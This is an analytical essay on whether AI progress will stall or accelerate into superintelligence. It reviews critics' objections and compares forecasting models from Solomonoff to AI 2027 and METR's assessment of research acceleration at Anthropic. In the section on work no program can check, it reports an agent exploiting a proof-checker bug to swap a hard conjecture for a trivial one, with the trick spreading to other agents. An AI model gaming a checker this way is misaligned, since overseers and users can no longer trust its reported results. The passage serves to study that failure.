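Newport's essay doesn't explain what would stop the extended methods, but other critics have proposed several obstacles. Some would halt progress until someone found a new method, while others would only slow it, so superintelligence could still arrive later.

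### Learning from people

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in text that people wrote. The model scores best when it gives each continuation the probability that a human writer would have produced it. According to the imitation argument, more data and bigger models therefore bring an AI closer to the abilities of the people who wrote the text, but never beyond them.

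This isn't quite right even for a model that only predicts text, because writers often record things they learned from the world and could not have worked out. A hospital record might list a patient's symptoms and then a diagnosis from a biopsy. To predict the diagnosis from the symptoms alone, a model would have to do something the doctor may have been unable to do. A model also learns from specialists in every field, so it can combine knowledge that no single person has.

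Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. A model tries many answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely, whether or not a person would have written them. AlphaZero surpassed human players through a similar process, as its predecessor AlphaGo Zero had in Go. Whenever the search found a better move than the network had suggested, training adjusted the network to suggest that move immediately, so the next search had a better starting point.

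So a model that also learns from results can surpass the people it first imitated. But most human work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that Go has.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper version of the argument, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed. An AI might use human concepts brilliantly but be unable to form new ones, because it received all its concepts ready-made in human language. They call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. People, by contrast, arrived at concepts such as force by observing the world and testing their guesses against it.

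They illustrate it by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

A model trained only on text from Newton's time probably couldn't have arrived at Einstein's theory of gravity, but nobody alive then could have either. More than two centuries of new observations and mathematics separate the two men's theories. A fairer test would give the model instruments, colleagues and plenty of time. The example shows that a fixed collection of text may not be enough for major discoveries, but it doesn't show that AI can't form new concepts.

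Claude's algorithm for 3-SAT shows that present methods can find things that generations of specialists missed. Someone who believes in the barrier could reply that the algorithm only recombines concepts mathematicians already had. The dispute will be hard to settle until the two sides agree on what counts as a new concept.

If the barrier exists, it might keep each AI near human level. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of such AIs could still amount to a superintelligence, and that an AI might get past the barrier by learning from its own sensors and experiments. The AI would have to wait for those experiments, so the barrier would slow AI down without stopping it.

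### Running out of text

Genewein and colleagues say that models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on, and they cite a 2024 estimate that developers could run out within the current decade. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If developers divide that growth equally between bigger models and more data, the amount of data doubles every year. A company that trains on 30 trillion tokens now would need roughly 960 trillion in five years, and people don't double the amount they write every year. Images and video might last longer, but people can't produce those fast enough either.

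AI-written text is the obvious substitute, and it has a mixed record. When developers repeatedly train models on the unfiltered output of earlier models, performance levels off and can get worse. This is partly because rare facts and unusual expressions appear less often in each round of output, so later models lose them.

Genewein and colleagues cite several projects that got better results by selecting or improving model output before training on it. For example, a model might attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times while a checker keeps only the correct solutions. The next model trains on those solutions and learns to solve similar problems on the first try. AlphaZero's network learned from its own searches in a similar way. Simulations can also supply data. Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks, and its developers repeatedly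 retrained it on selected records of simulated play.

A comparison with people suggests that the shortage comes from the learning method. Someone who read 400 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 60 years would read about 5.6 billion tokens, less than a five-thousandth of 30 trillion. The comparison is imperfect because people also learn by seeing and doing. But an AI that learned from text even a hundredth as efficiently as a person would already have more than enough text.

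A lack of new human text could halt one way of improving AI, but developers already have others. Genewein and colleagues conclude that limited data may slow progress without fundamentally blocking it. However, the most successful substitutes for human text need some way to separate good output from bad.

### Work that no program can check

A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests automatically, but it has no comparable way to check whether a research question is worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly. But if the gap persists, AI could far surpass people at mathematics and programming while remaining mediocre at deciding what to investigate.

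The CRUX project tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and access to AI chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

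| | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

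Their judgement was much worse. They started with ideas like the ones the human authors had first tried, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the project. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

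Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. This agent did find a suitable real-world dataset, but used up its credit in just over two days, before it could test its ideas properly.

Two research questions are too few to support a general conclusion. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either.

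Newer agents have done somewhat better, though the evidence is hard to interpret. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, and almost every paper scored zero under the strictest marking. But 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as training logs, so the zeros may partly reflect poor record-keeping. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed all the research integrity checks, compared with six of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

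In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions, and two AI models reviewed the five resulting papers. The reviewers' average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. AI reviewers may have the same blind spots as the agents, but these scores fit the CRUX result that the agents were better at carrying out research than at having new ideas.

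Developers might be able to train agents to have better judgement by using AI reviewers to score their work. The CRUX results don't show whether this would work. Both final papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked as accurate as a good one. One of the outside AI tools even recommended accepting early drafts.

Training an AI against an imperfect judge can also teach it to exploit the judge's flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which agents tried to prove difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some other agents protested and organized a boycott. An automatic judge of research would probably have many more loopholes than a proof checker.

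But people don't have an automatic judge of research either. They develop judgement over years by seeing which projects work out, and an AI could learn from the same results. Such feedback is slow and sparse, so AI may improve more slowly at open-ended work than at mathematics, but critics would need a further argument to show that it can't learn this judgement at all.

### Being right every time

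A model that solves famous problems may still make too many simple mistakes to work without supervision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model has to give 16 correct answers, four for each variant.

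The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the groups on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%. If its errors had been scattered at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given

0.978^16 ≈ 0.70

or 70% of the groups. It did better than that because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

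Mistakes in interpreting images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer thinking did little to prevent them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used high effort instead of low, the share of groups it passed rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. More computation while answering won't be enough to make such models reliable if they misread the picture.

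The test doesn't show that AI is less reliable than people. Human testers answered 90.8% of the groups' original questions correctly, but they didn't have to do so 16 times in a row. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the models probably make fewer mistakes on everyday questions.

Reliability is also improving. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of the groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 73.7%. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that the consistency of AI agents has improved more slowly than their accuracy. The lag may delay the use of AI for long unsupervised projects, but reliability has shown no sign so far of levelling off.

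### Whether ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions how fast AI can improve. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

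Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad replies that rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to the world's population, and it predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

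An earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022), develops two further objections. One is the bottleneck problem that Amdahl's law describes. The other is that hardware improvements don't translate directly into intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers didn't obviously become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other areas, exponential growth in computation produced only linear gains. However, whether the gains are linear depends on how they are measured. As Ord's chess example showed, a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

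These objections are about speed. Thorstad himself calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in 20 years. He considers that too slow for an intelligence explosion, but growth at that rate would still lead to superintelligence.

The main reply to Thorstad, *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety, and it points to evidence from machine learning that makes even the strong version plausible. Easy improvements may be running out, but AI can greatly increase the number of researchers looking for new ones. Progress speeds up if each improvement in AI adds research capacity faster than the next improvement gets harder, a condition that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence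 Explosion* (2026) sets out formally.

Existing data don't show whether AI research meets that condition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews estimates of the returns to software research, where a value above 1 means, roughly, that doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency. The middle estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and one other area, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. The 90% range for linear programming runs from 0.82 to 2.42, according to a correction in the discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper.

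The same discussion covers whether copies of an AI researcher would be as useful as new human colleagues. One author imagines duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. A company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less able people, while every copy of Ava is as good as the first. A reader agreed that this holds for a few copies, but thought shared blind spots would cripple a company staffed entirely by Avas.

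François Chollet made an older argument about speed in a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion. He claimed that intelligence always develops in a particular environment and for particular problems. He thought most human ability comes from language, tools and knowledge that civilization has built up, so a better brain alone wouldn't achieve much more. The argument was stronger in 2017, when many prominent AI systems learned a single game. Today's language models start with a large part of civilization's written knowledge and can use its software. They still depend on laboratories and factories, which improve more slowly.

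### Plateaus that didn't arrive

Recent test results give little support to the idea that present methods have already stalled. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, because models were scoring above 90% on popular older tests (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in a January 2025 paper, the best score they reported was 8%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 reached 48.4%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 74.2% using tools.

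AI improves most easily at tasks with definite answers, such as exam questions. The Remote Labor Index tests something closer to ordinary work, giving AI agents real freelance projects and measuring how often their results are at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of its Claude Opus 5.5. AI can therefore improve quickly even at work that people have to judge. But a freelance client has already decided what to make, while the agents in the CRUX study had to decide for themselves what would answer the question.

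The failure of past predictions of a plateau is weaker evidence against one than it seems, because someone who predicts a plateau every year will be wrong until one arrives. Rapid gains are evidence against the claim that better AI has already become too hard to find, but much weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, since both tests consist of tasks that human experts can already do.

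## What the two arguments do in forecasts of superintelligence

Anyone who forecasts superintelligence has to make assumptions about how much AI will speed up research, how many AI researchers there will be, and how far they can improve AI before something stops them. Small changes to these assumptions can move a forecast by decades.

### Solomonoff's model with limits added

The simplest forecasting model goes back to Solomonoff's 1985 paper. In it, digital researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the computers become infinitely fast after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The infinity means the model must stop being accurate at some point before then.

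A more realistic version sets a minimum time for each doubling. Suppose it is three months, because engineers need that long to build and install new chips, however fast the designers think. The first four doublings then take 3.75 years, and each later one takes three months. After four years, the computers are 32 times faster than at the start, and from then on their speed grows 16-fold each year.

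Suppose there is a ceiling 40 doublings above the starting point, a factor of about a trillion. The remaining 36 doublings take nine years, so the computers reach the ceiling after 12.75 years. The table shows how the result changes with the height of the ceiling.

| Height of the ceiling | Years to reach it with no minimum time | Years with a three-month minimum | Years if every doubling takes two years |
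|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings (8 times) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 4.0 | 5.25 | 20 |
| 40 doublings (about a trillion times) | 4.0 | 12.75 | 80 |

The ceiling determines how far the computers improve. The minimum time hardly matters if the ceiling is near, but it triples the time needed to reach a ceiling 40 doublings up. Even then, the computers reach the ceiling in less than a sixth of the time they would need if faster researchers didn't speed up the work.

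Solomonoff's model also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. But keeping up the pace of chip improvement has taken more and more researchers and money. Economists have an equation that allows for this.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In recent work on AI, the symbols have these meanings:

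- A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A means doing the same work with half the computation.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is the parallelism penalty. It is at most 1, and a lower value means that extra researchers add less.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, percentage growth in A slows down as ideas get harder to find. But when AI does the research, better software also provides more researchers. If C is the computing power available to run them, then

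L = CA

because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, this rate rises as A rises, so growth accelerates even if the company buys no more chips. If λ equals β, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth keeps slowing. Growth therefore accelerates only if the extra researchers' contribution more than offsets the increasing difficulty of the work.

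Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 7.7 years |
| 0 | The same | 40 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 1,700 years |

Nobody has measured these quantities precisely enough to choose between the rows. If β is 0.5, for example, 40 doublings take 53 years when λ is 0.48 but 7.7 years when λ is 0.7.

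The equation applies the parallelism penalty to all the extra labour. If a company could instead use better software to make each AI researcher think faster, it would avoid the penalty. Growth would then accelerate whenever β is less than 1, a much easier condition to meet, provided the researchers don't have to wait for anything. So the speed argument would strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion, but current chips make it much easier to run more copies than to run one copy much faster.

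The research equation allows for diminishing returns, but A keeps growing forever, so a forecaster who believes in a ceiling has to add one. The equation also describes efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not make AI good at work whose quality is hard to score. But he considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

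### Faster than exponential, but finite

In the research equation, each improvement is available immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time, and his main result is that this time determines whether growth can run to infinity.

Suppose a new generation arrives every six months and its capability is the square of the last one's. Starting from 2, capability goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and more than 4 billion after two and a half years. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite on every date. It can reach infinity by a fixed date only if there are infinitely many generations before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

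The time each generation takes also has to shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If the nth generation takes 2/n years, the total time grows without limit as generations are added. If it takes 2/n² years, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years, and capability could grow without limit in that time even if each generation added the same fixed amount.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing EUV lithography, the method that prints the finest chip patterns, could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

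He thinks an intelligence explosion might therefore go through these phases:

1. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
2. AI does more of the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time stops falling, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Progress slows as AI approaches a ceiling, and capability levels off.

With both limits added to Solomonoff's model, growth rates rise for 3.75 years, followed by nine years of fast exponential growth. Growth then stops abruptly instead of levelling off.

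A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence about how an explosion would end. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would never become infinite, even if the pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that growth doesn't need to accelerate to be dangerous, because if AI made progress ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of change.

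### A forecast from more copies alone

Some forecasts don't depend on a feedback loop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If that growth continued for ten years, effective compute would increase by a factor of 10 billion. For every AI copy that companies can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people.

They also consider what would happen if spending on chips stopped growing. Better chips and software would still cut the cost of a given job at least fourfold each year. An AI project that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Such projects could include work like the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

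A ceiling on the quality of thought wouldn't affect this forecast, because it doesn't assume that AI gets any better at thinking. The forecast depends on trends in chips and software lasting for a decade. Genewein and colleagues add that newer models may need much more computation, and that companies may use many of the chips for research instead of for running copies. Whether the copies would form a superintelligence depends on how well they work together.

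### AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes fast copies and a strong feedback loop. It starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the programming in AI research. By its definition, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human researchers, and each would finish tasks 30 times faster than the company's best programmer. This speed refers to how quickly tasks are finished, so the coders wouldn't have to think 30 times faster.

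They then estimate how long people alone would need to reach each further milestone, and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Speedup of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 15% chance of no time at all, otherwise 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
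| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

At 250 times the normal pace, 95 years of research would take four and a half months, close to the five months between the last two dates. In the median forecast, ASI therefore arrives about a year after the superhuman coder, even though people alone would need more than a century to get from one to the other.

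The speedup is just fivefold at first because programming is only one part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the coders would make programming about a hundred times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and discuss the results. Part of the gain would come from using chips better. Companies often run several projects at once so that the chips stay busy while people write code. If code took almost no time to write, a company could concentrate on its best ideas.

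*Takeoff Forecast* assumes no growth in training computation. It represents diminishing returns through very long estimates of the time people would need to do the research, rather than through a fixed ceiling. For the step to ASI, the 80% range for that time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even at 2,000 times the normal pace, a million years of research would take 500 years, which is in practice a ceiling. This is why the 80% range for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

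The scenario itself implies a smaller parallelism penalty, close to none. *When Decades Become Days* quotes its description of 400,000 copies of an AI called Agent-5, which share a memory bank and work as a "near-perfect hive mind". If λ were 0.5, those copies would get only about 630 times as much done as one copy.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress had so far gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

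### A software intelligence explosion

Forethought has studied whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion by improving software, without more chips. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* starts from AI that can fully automate AI research. Its model depends on how much this AI speeds up research at first, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software efficiency is from its ceiling. Because all three are uncertain, the model runs many times with different values.

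The results give about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress means the progress made in a year at the recent pace, including the gains from extra chips.

The researchers estimated the ceiling by asking various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In the discussion of the paper, one author calls the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and accepts the criticism that the range should be much wider. A wider range would make an extremely large explosion more likely, but it would also make an early end more likely if it extended downwards as well.

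The ceiling matters most for the larger explosion. If effective compute grows about one order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress requires ten orders of magnitude. Forethought separately estimates that software can still improve by 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, which would probably allow that. The more cautious estimate, based on matching human learning, is only three orders of magnitude, so software alone could provide three years of progress but not ten.

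### Waiting for chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with a million digital researchers could run short of chips for their experiments. The research equation leaves this out. Suppose research depends equally on labour and computing, so that doubling both doubles the total research effort, but doubling only one multiplies it by √2, or about 1.4. If the computing for experiments stays fixed, growth accelerates only if

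λ/2 > β

With λ at 0.6, β would have to be below 0.3 instead of below 0.6.

The problem is worse if labour can't replace computing at all beyond some point, because extra researchers would then have nothing useful to do until more chips arrived. But if labour and computing are good substitutes, researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether labour and computing are substitutes or complements in AI research. In their basic model, the two were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading AI systems in a second model, the two were complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. Size matters because a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model. If researchers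 have to test ideas at close to full size, each experiment needs more computing as AI advances.

The study can't settle the question because it covers only four companies and two reasonable models gave opposite results. Better software would also ease the shortage, since an experiment of a given size would need less computing power. A company that keeps buying chips could avoid the shortage for even longer, but its intelligence explosion would then depend partly on how fast factories can make chips.

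### AI's effect on research at Anthropic

Until late 2026, forecasters had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided some. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

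If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it has multiplied the pace by

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. With 1.4 in place of 2, the same calculation gives an AI speedup of only 1.3. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in open-ended work. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

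METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the prediction that a shortage of chips is about to stop the feedback loop. It is weaker evidence about whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, because AI companies are still adding chips.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the team member with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

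A speedup of 1.7 surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They stress that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is much harder than making employees 1.7 times more productive. One reason is that, in the research equation, a 1.7-fold increase in research output requires about 2.9 times as much labour if λ is 0.5.

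They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in automation that Anthropic has reported | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI helps employees, by their own estimates | Mid-2028 |
| Use the team's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

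Most of these dates are close together, but the methods share some evidence, since both METR's assessment and the automation figures come from Anthropic. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the feedback loop. The model gave a later date when the team also required it to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026.

The project's forecasts have also moved a lot in a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. By April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but swings this large suggest the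 next assessment could move the dates again.

The forecast for 2028 is for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Such AI might still fall short of ASI, which has to exceed them by far, so the forecast requires only a little room for improvement on the best people in most kinds of work. It would be wrong if present methods stalled at open-ended research or if top experts were already at the limit in many fields, but a limit far above them wouldn't affect it.

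Other forecasters reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks many people failed to take the AI companies' own reports seriously and are now correcting for that. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

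### What surveys of researchers found

In surveys, AI researchers have usually expected a slower step from human-level AI to superintelligence. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, the median answer was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of human-level AI.

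The respondents to both surveys answered before ChatGPT existed, so their answers don't show what researchers think after the results of 2026. The 30-year period also includes both superintelligence after one year and superintelligence after 25 years, but only the first would fit *AI 2027*.

### Doubts about speed and effects

Two essays from November 2026 accept that AI is advancing quickly but question how soon it will transform the world. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards.

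Williams is sceptical, partly because such a large, fast transformation would be unprecedented. But he thinks none of the objections he knows is decisive. At most, he argues, they show that progress will be slower, more uneven or less powerful than believers expect, but in the same direction. He also notes that believers have predicted AI's abilities better than many of their critics have. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

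A lack of precedent is a good reason to start with a low probability, but it matters less as direct measurements accumulate. METR's assessment is one such measurement, though it is noisy and comes from a single company.

Kapoor and colleagues focus on how AI's capabilities lead to effects on society. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently.

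Kapoor and colleagues' argument is compatible with superintelligence arriving soon. Hospitals and courts can delay the use of AI in medicine and law, but they have little influence over experiments inside an AI company. Slow institutions would therefore delay the effects of an intelligence explosion more than the explosion itself, unless governments limited the research directly. They doubt the usual forecasts of self-improvement for a separate reason, which is that most tests use tasks with easily checked answers.

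### Which assumption moves each forecast most

The forecasts differ in what they assume about speed, copies and ceilings, and each is most sensitive to a different number.

| Forecast | Speed and copies | Ceiling | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's model with limits | Researchers speed up as their computers do | 40 doublings up | The shortest possible generation time |
| Genewein and colleagues, on copies | Effective compute grows tenfold a year | None within ten years | How long the trends last |
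| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 30 times as many workers, each 30 times faster | None fixed, but returns diminish | How much research the step to ASI needs |
| Forethought, on software | AI automates all AI research on existing chips | An uncertain distance above the first such AI | How fast returns diminish, and for the largest explosions the ceiling |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI already makes progress 1.7 times faster | Above top experts at virtually all tasks | How much AI is speeding up research now |

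In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, halving every speedup would lengthen the median time between superhuman coder and ASI from one year to roughly two. Changing the amount of research needed has a much larger effect. At 250 times the normal pace, the last step would take three and a half days at the low end of their range for the research needed and 4,000 years at the high end.

The November forecast depends much less on such distant steps. If AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.3 instead of 1.7, the main reason for moving the date to 2027 would be much weaker, wherever the ceiling on intelligence lies. If the speedup is 1.7 and continues to grow, only a ceiling close to the level of today's best researchers would prevent a superhuman AI researcher. A higher ceiling could allow that milestone but still rule out ASI.
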